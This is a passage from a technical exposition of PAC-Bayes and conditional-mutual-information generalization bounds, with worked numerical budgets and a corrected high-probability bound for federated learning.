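The proof treats the held-out half as an ordinary test set. Given the training set S, the posterior P(W|S) is fixed. Let h(z) be the average loss on example z when W is drawn from this posterior, so h is a fixed function with values between 0 and 1. The held-out examples are n independent draws from D that are also independent of S, so the held-out loss is the average of n independent values of h, and its mean is the population loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound to δ/2 gives t = √(log(4/δ)/(2n)).

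The main bound also fails with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound both inequalities hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The generalization error is the gap between held-out and training loss plus the difference between population and held-out loss, so adding the two bounds completes the proof. The same argument gives a single-draw bound, with the loss of the drawn W in place of h.

The 4 in log(4/δ) is the product of two factors of 2, one for the split and one for the two directions in which an average can deviate from its mean. Someone who needs only an upper bound on the population loss can use log(2/δ). *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* still uses this conversion in 2026, in an appendix on CMI bounds.

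Converting held-out loss to population loss requires a posterior that does not depend on the held-out half. The main term does not need this condition because it covers every posterior at once. Suppose that Q puts all its probability on one network that has memorised all 2n examples, and that P equals Q. The KL term is zero and both halves have zero loss, so the main bound is correct. But the population loss may be 1/2, and the conversion fails because the network has seen the held-out examples.

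With a prior built from the supersample, the value of the bound depends on the held-out examples. Picking the training method with the smallest value lets those examples influence W, which invalidates the proof and so limits how freely the posterior can be optimised after seeing the data. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound that Simeone and Romano minimise over posteriors avoids this problem, because its prior is independent of the data and it limits the population loss directly. If the choice is among 20 methods that each use only S, a union bound over the methods repairs the proof by replacing log(4/δ) with log(80/δ). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction rises from 0.0148 to 0.0192.

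Average bounds need no correction because the held-out loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. Averaging over the data gives E[gap(W)] = E[gen(W, S)] exactly, so a bound on one also bounds the other. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) begins a proof with the same identity, for a loss that depends on the inner product of the parameters with a data point of length at most 1. In that setting, the average generalization error is at most a constant times 1/√n, regardless of the learner's accuracy. For a particular data set, the held-out and population losses differ. With n = 10,000, the held-out loss has a standard deviation of up to 0.005, so a correction of 0.0148 is about three standard deviations at that maximum.

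Someone who has the held-out examples can skip the KL term by measuring the loss on them and applying the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. With n = 10,000, the population loss exceeds the held-out loss by at most 0.012 with probability 95%. The KL term is instead useful for explaining the gap by how strongly the algorithm depends on its training examples.

### Many hypotheses at once

Leave the supersample aside for a moment and fix a hypothesis w. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, its population loss exceeds its training loss by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). A learning algorithm chooses w after seeing the data, so the inequality must hold for every hypothesis that the algorithm might return. If there are countably many, choose weights π(w) that add up to 1 and give hypothesis w the share π(w)·δ. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, all w satisfy

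L(w, D) ≤ L(w, S) + √( (log(1/π(w)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The weights are usually called a prior, but *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) notes that they need not express anybody's beliefs. They only divide δ among the hypotheses, and any division fixed in advance is valid. For instance, one can write each hypothesis in a prefix-free code and give a hypothesis of b bits the weight 2⁻ᵇ. This adds b·log 2 nats to its confidence term, so 100 nats corresponds to a description of about 144 bits.

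With M equally weighted hypotheses, the union bound adds log M to the confidence term log(1/δ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier has an error rate of 0.26 on the data. With δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.062, so its population error is at most 0.322 with probability at least 95%. Alquier's second example is a network with 100 hidden units for images of 100 × 100 pixels, in which every weight is +1 or −1, so there are 2 to the power 1,000,100 possible networks. With 10,000 examples the formula gives an added term of about 5.9, far above the largest possible error of 1. The tutorial prints 13.58, which does not follow from its formula, but the bound is useless with either value. With a million examples the term is still 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random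 guessing between two classes.

The cost log(1/π(w)) is a KL divergence. If P puts all its probability on w, the average of log(P/π) has only one term, log(1/π(w)), so

KL(P ‖ π) = log( 1/π(w) ).

For point masses, the PAC-Bayes bound and the weighted union bound have the same main term. Van Erven accordingly calls PAC-Bayes a continuous union bound in a subtitle. Alquier mentions Catoni's argument that PAC-Bayes bounds are more than that.

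In the majority-vote example from the first section, a union bound weighted by the marginal posterior assigns failure probability δ/4 to output 0 and 3δ/4 to output 1. This adds log 4 and log(4/3) to the respective confidence terms, which are the KL terms in the earlier table.

**A better bound for deterministic algorithms.** Once the supersample is fixed, a deterministic algorithm can return at most 2ⁿ hypotheses, one for each string of selector bits. For each of them the gap is sub-Gaussian with variance 1/n, so it exceeds t with probability at most exp(−nt²/2) over the bits. Let π be the marginal posterior and set this probability to π(w)·δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

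gap(W) ≤ √( (2/n)·(KL( P(W|Z̃,U) ‖ P(W|Z̃) ) + log(1/δ)) ).

Hellström and Durisi withdrew this formula, which lacks the term log √n, in their correction. So for deterministic algorithms the formula correctly bounds the gap from above, and a two-sided version only replaces log(1/δ) with log(2/δ).

In this case, the best value of the tuning parameter λ for hypothesis w depends only on π(w), so one can fix a separate λ for every hypothesis before flipping the coins. Van Erven uses this to optimise λ for each hypothesis in a countable class without loosening the bound, and adds that the method does not carry over to randomised posteriors.

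**What the KL divergence saves.** For a randomised posterior on a countable class, the weighted union bound charges log(1/π(w)) for each hypothesis separately. The average charge is

E[ log(1/π(W)) ] = KL(P ‖ π) + H(P), with W drawn from P,

where H(P) is the entropy of the posterior, the average of log(1/P(W)). PAC-Bayes saves the entropy. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally weighted hypotheses and the posterior is uniform over 2¹⁰ that fit the data about equally well. The union bound costs 13.9 nats and the KL divergence is 6.9. The difference reflects the weakness of the union bound when failures coincide, since hypotheses with similar losses tend to fail on the same data.

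With a continuous prior, each hypothesis has weight zero, so the union bound is vacuous, but the KL divergence can still be small. For example, if a single parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the divergence is 2.3 nats. Specifying the parameter exactly would take infinitely many nats.

PAC-Bayes can do this because it limits the total prior weight of the bad hypotheses and does not treat them one at a time. On the event X ≤ √n/δ from the derivation, Markov's inequality under Q shows that the hypotheses with |gap(w)| > t have a total prior probability of at most

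(√n/δ)·exp(−(n−1)t²/2).

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and t = 0.1, the set's total weight is below 10⁻¹⁸. A posterior that puts all its probability on this set has a KL divergence of at least 42 nats from the prior. A single hypothesis whose weight exceeds the total cannot be in the set, which is the ordinary union bound with an extra log √n term.

**Choosing among priors.** The prior must not depend on the selector bits, and picking whichever of several priors gives the smallest KL term violates this. The remedy is to use a weighted mixture of the candidates as the prior. If candidate Qⱼ has weight pⱼ in the mixture Q, then

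KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ Qⱼ) + log(1/pⱼ) for every j,

because Q is nowhere smaller than pⱼ·Qⱼ. With ten equally weighted candidates, the choice costs at most 2.3 nats. Alquier uses the same construction to choose between whole families of models.

### Grids of tuning parameters and repeated looks

The derivation chose λ from a list of m values fixed in advance, which adds log m to the confidence term. Alquier also considers the list of all whole numbers from 1 to n, which adds log n. A list of powers of e adds less, and Langford and Caruana used one in 2001.

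A list of λ values need not cover the whole range from 1 to n. The best λ is √(2n·(KL + log(m/δ))), which is never below √(2n·log(m/δ)). Van Erven uses a limit of this kind to find where a grid should start. If the best λ is above n, the bound exceeds 1, so the list needs no values above n. With n = 10,000, m = 4 and a share δ = 0.025, the useful range runs from about 320 to 10,000. Four values spaced by a factor of e cover this range, which is why the short list in the previous section was enough.

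The next table gives the main term for a KL term of 100 nats, n = 10,000 and a share of 0.025. Squaring bounds the gap from above and below, while the lists bound it only from above.

| Method | Cost in nats | Main term |
|---|---|---|
| Four values: 500, 1,400, 3,800 and 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.1451 |
| Ten powers of e, from 1 to 8,103 | 2.3 | 0.1515 |
| 97 powers of 1.1, from 1 to 9,412 | 4.6 | 0.1473 |
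| All whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.1503 |
| Squaring the gap | 4.6 | 0.1472 |

The ten powers of e give the worst bound, even though they add little to the confidence term, because the best λ here is about 1,460 and the nearest power is 1,097. The four-value list gives the best bound because it happens to include 1,400, which is close to the optimum. The powers of 1.1 always include a value close to the optimum, and they add almost the same amount to the confidence term as squaring does. All five results lie within 5% of each other.

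Sample size can play the same role as λ in the union bound. Someone who recomputes a bound as data arrive, and stops when it looks good, needs it to hold at every n at once. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give sample size n the share 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. This adds 2·log(πn/√6) to the confidence term at sample size n, which is 18.9 nats at n = 10,000. The smaller shares apply to both inequalities, so for a KL term of 100 nats the sum of main term and correction rises from 0.162 to 0.194. With only ten sample sizes, chosen in advance, each inequality's confidence term grows by 2.3 nats and the sum is 0.167.

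### A budget for 10,000 examples

Take n = 10,000 training examples, a KL term of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, and give half of δ to each inequality. With the corrected main term of Hellström and Durisi, the quantities under the first square root are as follows:

- the KL term: 100 nats
- log √n, from squaring the gap: 4.61
- log(1/δ): 3.00
- log 2, from halving δ: 0.69

The terms add up to 108.29 nats, so the main term is √(2 × 108.29 / 9,999) ≈ 0.147. The held-out correction is √(log 80 / 20,000) ≈ 0.015. With probability at least 95%, the population loss is therefore within 0.162 of the training loss. If the average training loss is 0.02, the average population loss is at most 0.182.

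| n | δ | Main term | Held-out correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.147 | 0.015 | 0.162 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.020 | 0.170 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.154 | 0.028 | 0.182 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.085 |

Quadrupling the data almost exactly halves the total if the KL term stays at 100 nats, though for a real algorithm that term may grow with n. The ratio is not exactly one half because log √n rises by 0.69 nats.

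Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes failure fifty times less likely and raises the total by only 5%. This adds log 50, or 3.9 nats, to both logarithms. The main term already has 108 nats, so it grows by only 1.8%. The correction starts with only 4.4 nats and grows by 38%, but it is a small part of the total. With a KL term of 1 nat, the confidence terms dominate, and the same change raises the total by 24%, from 0.058 to 0.072.

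An uneven split of δ can improve the bound only slightly. One extra nat in the confidence term raises the correction by about 0.0017 and the main term by about 0.0007, so the correction should get the larger share of δ. The best split, roughly 0.014 for the main term and 0.036 for the correction, lowers the total from 0.1620 with an even split to 0.1617. A poor split also does little harm, since 0.045 for the main term and 0.005 for the correction gives a total of 0.1641. An even split is good enough for any bound with a few inequalities, including those in federated learning that contain two KL terms.

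The supersample loosens the bound more than any of these confidence terms does. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound has the smaller factor 1/(2n) under the square root and needs no held-out correction. With the logarithmic term that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state, and the same n and δ, it reaches 0.162 only at a KL term of about 517 nats. So the supersample gives a tighter bound here only if it lets one choose a prior that cuts the KL term to less than a fifth of its value in the ordinary bound. For average bounds the threshold is a quarter. Hellström and Durisi show that the CMI bound is tighter than the I(W; S) bound whenever the mutual information between W and the whole supersample exceeds three times the CMI, and I(W; S) is the sum of these two quantities.

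## A case with two KL terms: federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train one shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Each client trains on its own examples, and the server combines the results, typically by averaging the clients' models. Clients differ; in a collection of handwritten characters, for instance, each client may be one writer. The shared model will later be used on new characters, both from writers who took part in training and from writers who did not.

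Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, prove a high-probability bound with two KL terms, one for the choice of clients and one for the choice of examples. The published proof has gaps. Closing them requires a third inequality, so δ must be split among three inequalities instead of two.

### New clients and new data

Suppose a large population of clients, each with its own distribution of examples. Training uses K clients drawn independently from this population, and each contributes n independent examples, so the training set S has Kn examples. D is now the distribution of one example from a client drawn at random from the population, and L(w, D) is the expected loss on such an example. The bound for independent examples does not apply to S as a whole, because two examples from the same client resemble each other more than two examples from different clients.

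The generalization error is the sum of two gaps, which Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, define as follows:

- Participation gap: the expected loss on new clients minus the expected loss on new data from the participating clients.
- Out-of-sample gap: the expected loss on new data from the participating clients minus the training loss.

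To measure both, Yuan and colleagues set aside some clients, for example 20%, and then some of the examples of every remaining client. They observed significant participation gaps on four image tasks and two text tasks. The size of the gap depends on how the clients differ. It was clear when they divided handwritten digits among clients by writer, but not significant when they artificially gave each client its own mix of labels, even though these mixes were more uneven than in the natural division. If all clients have the same distribution, the participation gap is zero for every hypothesis.

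### Client bits and example bits

The supersample now has two levels.

1. Draw K pairs of clients from the population.
2. For each of these 2K clients, draw n pairs of examples. The supersample Z̃ consists of all 4Kn examples.
3. Flip a fair coin Vᵢ for each pair of clients to decide which of the two takes part in training. These are the client bits V.
4. Flip a fair coin for each pair of examples to decide which of the two is for training. These are the example bits U.

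A client that does not take part also has example bits, though they have no effect on the training set. They are flipped anyway so that every client has a held-out half.

Research on meta-learning, in which a learner uses several tasks to do better on a new one, had already used such constructions with tasks in place of clients. *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning* (2020) has one set of bits for tasks and one for samples within tasks, and *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) uses the same design. In meta-learning the model trains further on the new task, whereas here it is applied unchanged to a new client.

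The conditional posterior is now P(W|Z̃,U,V), and there are two ways to average it:

P(W|Z̃,U) = the average of P(W|Z̃,U,V) over the client bits V

P(W|Z̃,V) = the average of P(W|Z̃,U,V) over the example bits U

The client KL term is the divergence of the conditional posterior from P(W|Z̃,U). It measures how well an observer who has the supersample and the example bits could infer from the model which clients took part, and it is at most K log 2. The data KL term is the divergence of the same posterior from P(W|Z̃,V). Here the observer knows which clients took part and tries to infer which of their examples the algorithm used, and the term is at most Kn log 2.

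A model that reveals one training example and nothing else has a data KL term of log 2. Its client KL term is also log 2, because the example reveals which client it came from. Revealing a second example from the same client adds another log 2 to the data KL term but nothing to the client KL term.

### The published theorem and its average counterpart

For losses between 0 and 1, Theorem 3.2 of Wang and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ over Z̃, U and V,

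| E[L(W, D) − L(W, S)] | ≤ √( (2·KL( P(W|Z̃,U,V) ‖ P(W|Z̃,U) ) + 2·log(√K/δ)) / (K − 1) ) + √( (2·KL( P(W|Z̃,U,V) ‖ P(W|Z̃,V) ) + 2·log(√(Kn)/δ)) / (Kn − 1) ),

where W on the left comes from the conditional posterior. Each square root has the form of the one-level bound. The client KL term stands over the number of clients, and the data KL term stands over the total number of examples.

The paper's Corollary 3.1 bounds the average error:

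| E[L(W, D) − L(W, S)] | ≤ √( 2·I(W; V|Z̃,U) / K ) + √( 2·I(W; U|Z̃,V) / (Kn) ),

where the expectation also runs over the data and both sets of bits. The two conditional mutual informations are the averages of the two KL terms, so the high-probability theorem looks like the average bound plus confidence terms.

An earlier version from March 2025, *Conditional Mutual Information Framework for Federated Learning*, has the same formula as Theorem 4.2. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) recovers the average bound as a special case of a bound for any number of levels, but proves no high-probability bounds.

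### Three gaps in the proof

The proof bounds the participation gap and the out-of-sample gap separately, then adds the two bounds. For each gap, it uses the argument that squares the gap and applies Markov's inequality.

Each of the two inequalities fails with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, as the proof correctly has it. The last step replaces δ with δ/2, which should change the logarithms to log(2√K/δ) and log(2√(Kn)/δ). The printed theorem omits the 2 in both, so the logarithm under each square root is too small by 0.69 nats.

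A more serious gap is that the proof replaces the average loss on the K fresh clients, the ones that the client bits left out, with the population loss L(W, D). With the supersample and the example bits fixed, the client bits only swap the two clients in each pair, so the argument compares the participating clients with the fresh ones. The average loss on the fresh clients equals L(W, D) in expectation but not for a particular draw. For example, if the model errs on every example from half the population and on none from the other half, then with K = 100 the average over the fresh clients has a standard deviation of 0.05 around the population loss of 0.5.

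The two halves of the proof also average the held-out loss over different sets of examples. The proof uses one held-out example from each participating client for the participation gap, but all n for the out-of-sample gap. Adding the inequalities should cancel the participating clients' held-out loss, but an average over K examples does not cancel an average over Kn.

Both substitutions are valid in the proof of the average bound, because one held-out example has the same expected loss as n of them and the fresh clients have the same expected loss as the population. Neither is valid when the claim is about the data actually drawn.

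The proof does not establish the theorem for algorithms that learn from their data, but this does not show that the printed inequality is false. For an algorithm that ignores its data, both KL terms are zero. With K = 100, n = 600 and δ = 0.05, the printed bound is then 0.344, and it holds because Hoeffding's inequality for K independent client averages limits the gap to 0.136.

### A repaired bound

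Let H(w) be the average loss of w on the held-out examples of the participating clients, all n from each. Let F(w) be the same average for the fresh clients. Then

L(w, D) − L(w, S) = [L(w, D) − F(w)] + [F(w) − H(w)] + [H(w) − L(w, S)].

H and F now cancel exactly because the same averages appear on both sides of each join. Hellström and Durisi treat meta-learning similarly, using one auxiliary loss in both steps of their derivation.

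**Fresh clients against participating clients.** With the supersample and the example bits fixed, each pair of clients contributes the difference between its two held-out averages to F − H, with a sign set by the client bit. The difference lies in [−1, 1], so F − H is sub-Gaussian with variance 1/K for a fixed hypothesis. The one-level theorem then applies with K in place of n and P(W|Z̃,U) as the prior.

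To compare held-out data with training data, we fix the supersample and the client bits. The participating clients have Kn pairs of examples, and the example bits determine the sign of each pair's loss difference. The one-level theorem then applies with Kn in place of n and P(W|Z̃,V) as the prior.

The held-out correction from the one-level case applies with the K fresh clients in place of the held-out examples. Each fresh client gives one number between 0 and 1, its average held-out loss over the posterior. The mean of these K numbers therefore differs from its population value by at most √(log(2/δ′)/(2K)) with probability at least 1 − δ′.

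With δ′ = δ/3 for each inequality, the union bound gives the following. With probability at least 1 − δ over Z̃, U and V,

| E[L(W, D) − L(W, S)] | ≤ √( (2·KL( P(W|Z̃,U,V) ‖ P(W|Z̃,U) ) + 2·log(3√K/δ)) / (K − 1) ) + √( (2·KL( P(W|Z̃,U,V) ‖ P(W|Z̃,V) ) + 2·log(3√(Kn)/δ)) / (Kn − 1) ) + √( log(6/δ) / (2K) ).

The three parts are the client term, the data term and the fresh-client term. The fresh-client term has K rather than Kn in the denominator because the n examples from one client depend on each other through that client.

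The same dependence causes an error in the paper's Theorem 3.3, which bounds the excess risk, the difference in population loss between the trained model and the best hypothesis w*. For an algorithm that minimises the training loss, the excess risk is at most the generalization error plus L(w*, S) − L(w*, D). Wang and colleagues bound this difference by √(log(2/δ)/(2Kn)), treating the Kn examples as independent. Suppose w* errs on every example from half the clients in the population and on none from the rest. Then L(w*, S) is the fraction of the K sampled clients on which w* errs. With K = 100, n = 600 and δ = 0.05, the claimed bound is 0.0055, but the difference is within ±0.0055 only when w* errs on exactly 50 of the 100 clients, which happens in 8% of draws. Replacing Kn with K gives a bound of 0.136, and its failure probability must be counted as part of δ.

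### One hundred clients with 600 examples each

Take K = 100, n = 600 and δ = 0.05, with a client KL term of 5 nats and a data KL term of 100 nats.

- Client term: log(3·10/0.05) = 6.40, so the term is √(2 × 11.40 / 99) ≈ 0.480.
- Data term: log(3·244.9/0.05) = 9.60, so the term is √(2 × 109.60 / 59,999) ≈ 0.060.
- Fresh-client term: √(log 120 / 200) ≈ 0.155.

The total is 0.695. The printed theorem would give 0.516, or 0.532 with the missing factor of 2 restored, so the fresh-client term accounts for nearly all of the increase. As in the one-level case, splitting δ unevenly helps little. Giving 0.0005 to the data inequality, 0.028 to the client inequality and 0.0215 to the fresh clients lowers the total to 0.681.

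If the two mutual informations were also 5 and 100 nats, the average bound would be 0.316 + 0.058 = 0.374. The data terms of the two bounds are almost equal. The client terms differ because the confidence level and the squaring step add 6.4 nats to the 5 nats of information in the high-probability bound, so most of that bound's client term does not come from the model. With both KL terms at zero, the high-probability bound would still be 0.532.

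The next table keeps the KL terms and δ as they are and varies K and n. The totals come from unrounded terms.

| Clients K | Examples per client n | Client term | Data term | Fresh-client term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0.480 | 0.060 | 0.155 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 0.480 | 0.006 | 0.155 | 0.641 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.158 | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.268 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.128 |

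Collecting a hundred times more data from the same clients lowers the bound by 8%, while spreading the original 60,000 examples over ten times as many clients lowers it by 61%. The number of clients determines the rate, and the number of examples per client matters only once there are enough clients that the data term makes up a noticeable part of the bound.

This is a property of the problem as well as of the bound. Survey statisticians have long known it from clustered samples, such as households in the same street. Filatrella and colleagues trace design effect and effective sample size to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. If two examples from one client have losses with correlation ρ, then Kn examples estimate the loss of a fixed hypothesis as precisely as Kn/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, the 60,000 examples are equivalent to about 1,940 independent ones, and more data from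 the same 100 clients could not raise that above 2,000. Filatrella and colleagues also compute the exact average error of a learner that returns the mean of normally distributed data. When the variance between clients equals the variance within them, the sampling of clients contributes n times as much to that error as the sampling of individual examples.

The assumed client KL term of 5 nats favors a small bound. It corresponds to a model that reveals about seven of its clients, while 100 nats correspond to about 144 training examples, so nearly all the revealed examples come from a handful of clients. If the model revealed 144 examples at random positions among the 60,000, they would come from about 76 different clients. The client KL term would then be about 53 nats, and the client term of the bound alone would be 1.10. With the other terms as above, the total exceeds 1 once the client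 KL term exceeds 24 nats, about a third of its maximum of 69.

As with held-out examples, anyone who actually has 100 fresh clients can get a better bound by testing the model on them. With probability 95%, the population loss is then at most 0.122 above the measured loss.

### Clients that are alike

Wang and colleagues interpret the client information I(W; V|Z̃,U) as the effect of differences between clients. They mistakenly state that it vanishes if all clients have the same distribution, arguing that the client bits then have no influence on the model once the supersample and the example bits are known. In fact, the client bits still decide which examples the algorithm trains on, so every client bit can be recovered from a model that memorises those examples. The information is then K log 2, its maximum, even if all clients have the same distribution.

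The corollary drawn from this, a bound with only the data term, is nevertheless correct. When the clients are identical, the participation gap is zero for every hypothesis, so the bound needs no client term. One can then pool the data and apply the one-level theorem to Kn independent examples. For 100 nats, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.060 plus a held-out correction of 0.006, together a tenth of the two-level total.

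Filatrella and colleagues avoid the problem by conditioning on the two client distributions in each pair instead of the clients' examples, so their client information vanishes when the distributions coincide. This improvement does not carry over to the PAC-Bayes argument, which concerns the posterior for the examples actually drawn. That posterior depends on the client bits through those examples, and no prior that ignores the client bits has a smaller expected KL divergence than P(W|Z̃,U).

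Similarity between clients can enter the high-probability bound in another way. Suppose that, on the supersample drawn, every hypothesis that training could return has held-out losses within c of each other on any two paired clients. The variance of F − H for a fixed hypothesis is then at most c²/K, and the whole client term is multiplied by c. With c = 0.1, it falls from 0.480 to 0.048, below the data term. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every possible output, and the fresh-client term stays at 0.155 unless the clients' losses are known to be close across the whole population.

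## How large the KL term is and how it is computed

The bound falls like 1/√n only if the KL term stays nearly constant as n grows. The next table gives the bound's main term for δ = 0.05 under four assumptions about how the KL term grows.

| KL term (nats) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at every n | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 10·log n | 0.389 | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.017 |
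| √n | 0.276 | 0.147 | 0.081 | 0.045 |
| 0.05·n | 0.336 | 0.319 | 0.317 | 0.316 |

If the KL term is of order √n, the bound shrinks only as n^(-1/4). If the KL term grows in proportion to n, the bound levels off at a constant, which is √0.1 when the KL term is 0.1n.

### The ceiling of n·log 2

The marginal posterior is an average over all 2ⁿ selector strings, and the true string is one of them. Dropping the other terms gives

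P(W|Z̃) ≥ 2⁻ⁿ · P(W|Z̃,U).

So the log-ratio of the two posteriors is at most n·log 2 for every hypothesis, and its average, the KL term, is at most n·log 2 for every draw of the data. When the KL term equals n·log 2, the main term is larger than √(2·log 2) ≈ 1.18. The bound is then vacuous, because the gap between two losses in [0,1] is at most 1.

The bound is below 1 when the KL term is less than (n−1)/2 − log(√n/δ), which is about 72% of the ceiling for large n. A useful bound requires a much smaller KL term. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the KL term must be at most 42 nats (61 bits), or 0.6% of the ceiling, to keep the main term at or below 0.1.

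For a deterministic learner, the conditional posterior puts probability 1 on the actual output. The marginal posterior gives that output a probability s, the share of the 2ⁿ selector strings that lead to it. The KL term is therefore log(1/s). A learner that ignores its data has s = 1 and a KL term of zero. A neural network trained with a fixed random seed usually has s = 2⁻ⁿ, because swapping a single training example changes at least the last digits of some weight. The KL term is then n log 2, and the bound is vacuous even if the network generalizes well.

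### Counting the possible outputs

Suppose the learner can return at most K different hypotheses for a given supersample. Then the KL term, averaged over the selector bits, is the mutual information between the output and those bits. This is at most the entropy of the output, which is at most log K.

The KL term can be larger for a single draw if the learner returns a rare output. Outputs that each have probability below δ/K have a total probability below δ, so the KL term of a deterministic learner is at most log(K/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) uses a similar argument that also covers randomised learners.

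A different prior removes the exception. Let Q be uniform over the K possible outputs. The list of outputs depends on the supersample but not on the bits, so Q is a valid prior, and

KL(P ‖ Q) = log K − H(P) ≤ log K for every draw,

where H(P) is again the entropy of the posterior. It remains to bound K.

**Finite classes.** If the class has M hypotheses, K is at most M.

**VC classes.** The VC dimension d of a class of yes/no classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class with a small VC dimension can still have infinitely many members, so K is not automatically finite. Steinke and Zakynthinou consider learners with a consistency property: if the training inputs are relabelled with the output hypothesis's predictions, and any further inputs labelled by that hypothesis are added, the learner returns the same hypothesis. Each possible output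 then corresponds to a different labelling of the 2n inputs in the supersample. A lemma of Sauer and Shelah limits the number of labellings to e²·nᵈ, so log K ≤ d·log n + 2. A learner can meet the condition by ranking all hypotheses in advance and returning the highest-ranked one among those with the lowest training loss.

The result fails without the condition. For example, threshold classifiers, which output "yes" for every number above some t, have VC dimension 1. Usually a whole interval of values of t gives the same training loss, so a learner can encode its entire training set in the low-order digits of t, which makes its CMI close to n·log 2.

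A compression scheme selects k of its training examples and computes its output from those alone. A support vector machine, for example, depends only on its support vectors. There are at most (2n)ᵏ ways to choose k examples from the supersample, so log K ≤ k·log(2n).

The KL term for one draw can be far from its average. Consider a learner that returns the smallest training example labelled "yes" as its threshold. The smallest "yes" example in the supersample is in the training set with probability 1/2. If it is not, and the next smallest belongs to a different pair, that one is in the training set with probability 1/2, and so on. Steinke and Zakynthinou calculate that the average information is below 2·log 2 ≈ 1.39 nats for every n, although the mutual information I(W; S) is infinite for continuous data. With probability at least 95% over the bits, the KL term is at most log 40 ≈ 3.7 nats.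 But if the n smallest "yes" examples come from n different pairs and are all held out, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the KL term reaches n·log 2.

### Private and stable algorithms

An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that such an algorithm has CMI at most ε²n/2. Their bound holds for every supersample, but only on average over the selector bits.

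A weaker bound holds for every draw. A selector string that differs from U in k places changes k training examples, so any output has at least e^(−kε) times the probability it has under U. Averaging this factor over all 2ⁿ strings gives ((1 + e^(−ε))/2)ⁿ. The KL term is therefore at most n·log(2/(1 + e^(−ε))), which is slightly less than nε/2 for small ε and approaches n·log 2 as ε grows.

For a fixed ε, the limits on the KL term, both on average and for every draw, are proportional to n. A KL term of ε²n/2 makes the main term of the bound level off near ε, so the bound keeps improving only if ε shrinks as n grows. With ε = 1/√n and n = 10,000, the limits are 0.5 nats on average and 50 nats for every draw.

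| Property of the learner | Average over the selector bits | Every draw | Value in nats at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M hypotheses | log M | log M, with a uniform prior | M = 1,000,000: 13.8 |
| VC dimension d, consistent learner | d·log n + 2 | the same, with a uniform prior on the possible outputs | d = 10: 94.1 |
| Compression to k examples | k·log(2n) | the same, with a uniform prior on the possible outputs | k = 10: 99.0 |
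| ε-differential privacy | ε²n/2 | n·log(2/(1 + e^(−ε))) | ε = 0.1: 50 on average, 488 for every draw |

An algorithm can have a small KL term without being differentially private. For example, an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen training example is not ε-differentially private for any ε, because the published example would have probability zero if it were not in the data. But replacing one example changes the output distribution by only 1/n in total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to the same event. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the CMI by n times this distance, which is 1 nat here. If the examples in the supersample are all different, the KL term is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats for every draw.

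The CMI can also shrink as n grows. A parity function outputs whether the number of ones in certain positions of a d-bit string is odd. With n random labelled strings, a wrong parity function fits all the labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so by the union bound a learner that fits its data returns a wrong function with probability at most 2^(d−n). Steinke and Zakynthinou's argument then bounds the CMI by 2^(d−n)·(n·log 2 + 1), which is about 0.00003 nats for d = 20 and n = 40. The CMI is an average over both supersamples and bits, and the KL term can be much larger on the rare data sets that leave the function undetermined.

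### When the information has to be large

Many neural networks reach zero training error. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks*, show that the average population loss of such a learner is at most CMI/(n·log 2). Read the other way round, the inequality is a lower bound on the information:

CMI ≥ n·log 2 · (average population loss).

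Because the learner classifies all its training examples correctly, any supersample example it misclassifies must be in the held-out half. An error in a pair therefore determines that pair's selector bit.

A network with zero training error and a 2% error rate on new data has a CMI of at least 139 nats when n = 10,000. With a KL term of that size and δ = 0.05, the main term is 0.171, more than eight times the true gap of 0.02. If noisy labels keep the error rate on new data at 10% or above, the CMI is at least 0.069·n, and a KL term of that size keeps the main term above 0.37 for every n. No choice of prior avoids this, because using the marginal posterior as the prior already gives the smallest average KL term.

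In that example the true gap also stays at 10%. In stochastic convex optimization, the learner picks a parameter vector from a bounded set to minimise a convex loss over an unknown distribution. In some of these problems, the gap vanishes but the information still grows in proportion to n.

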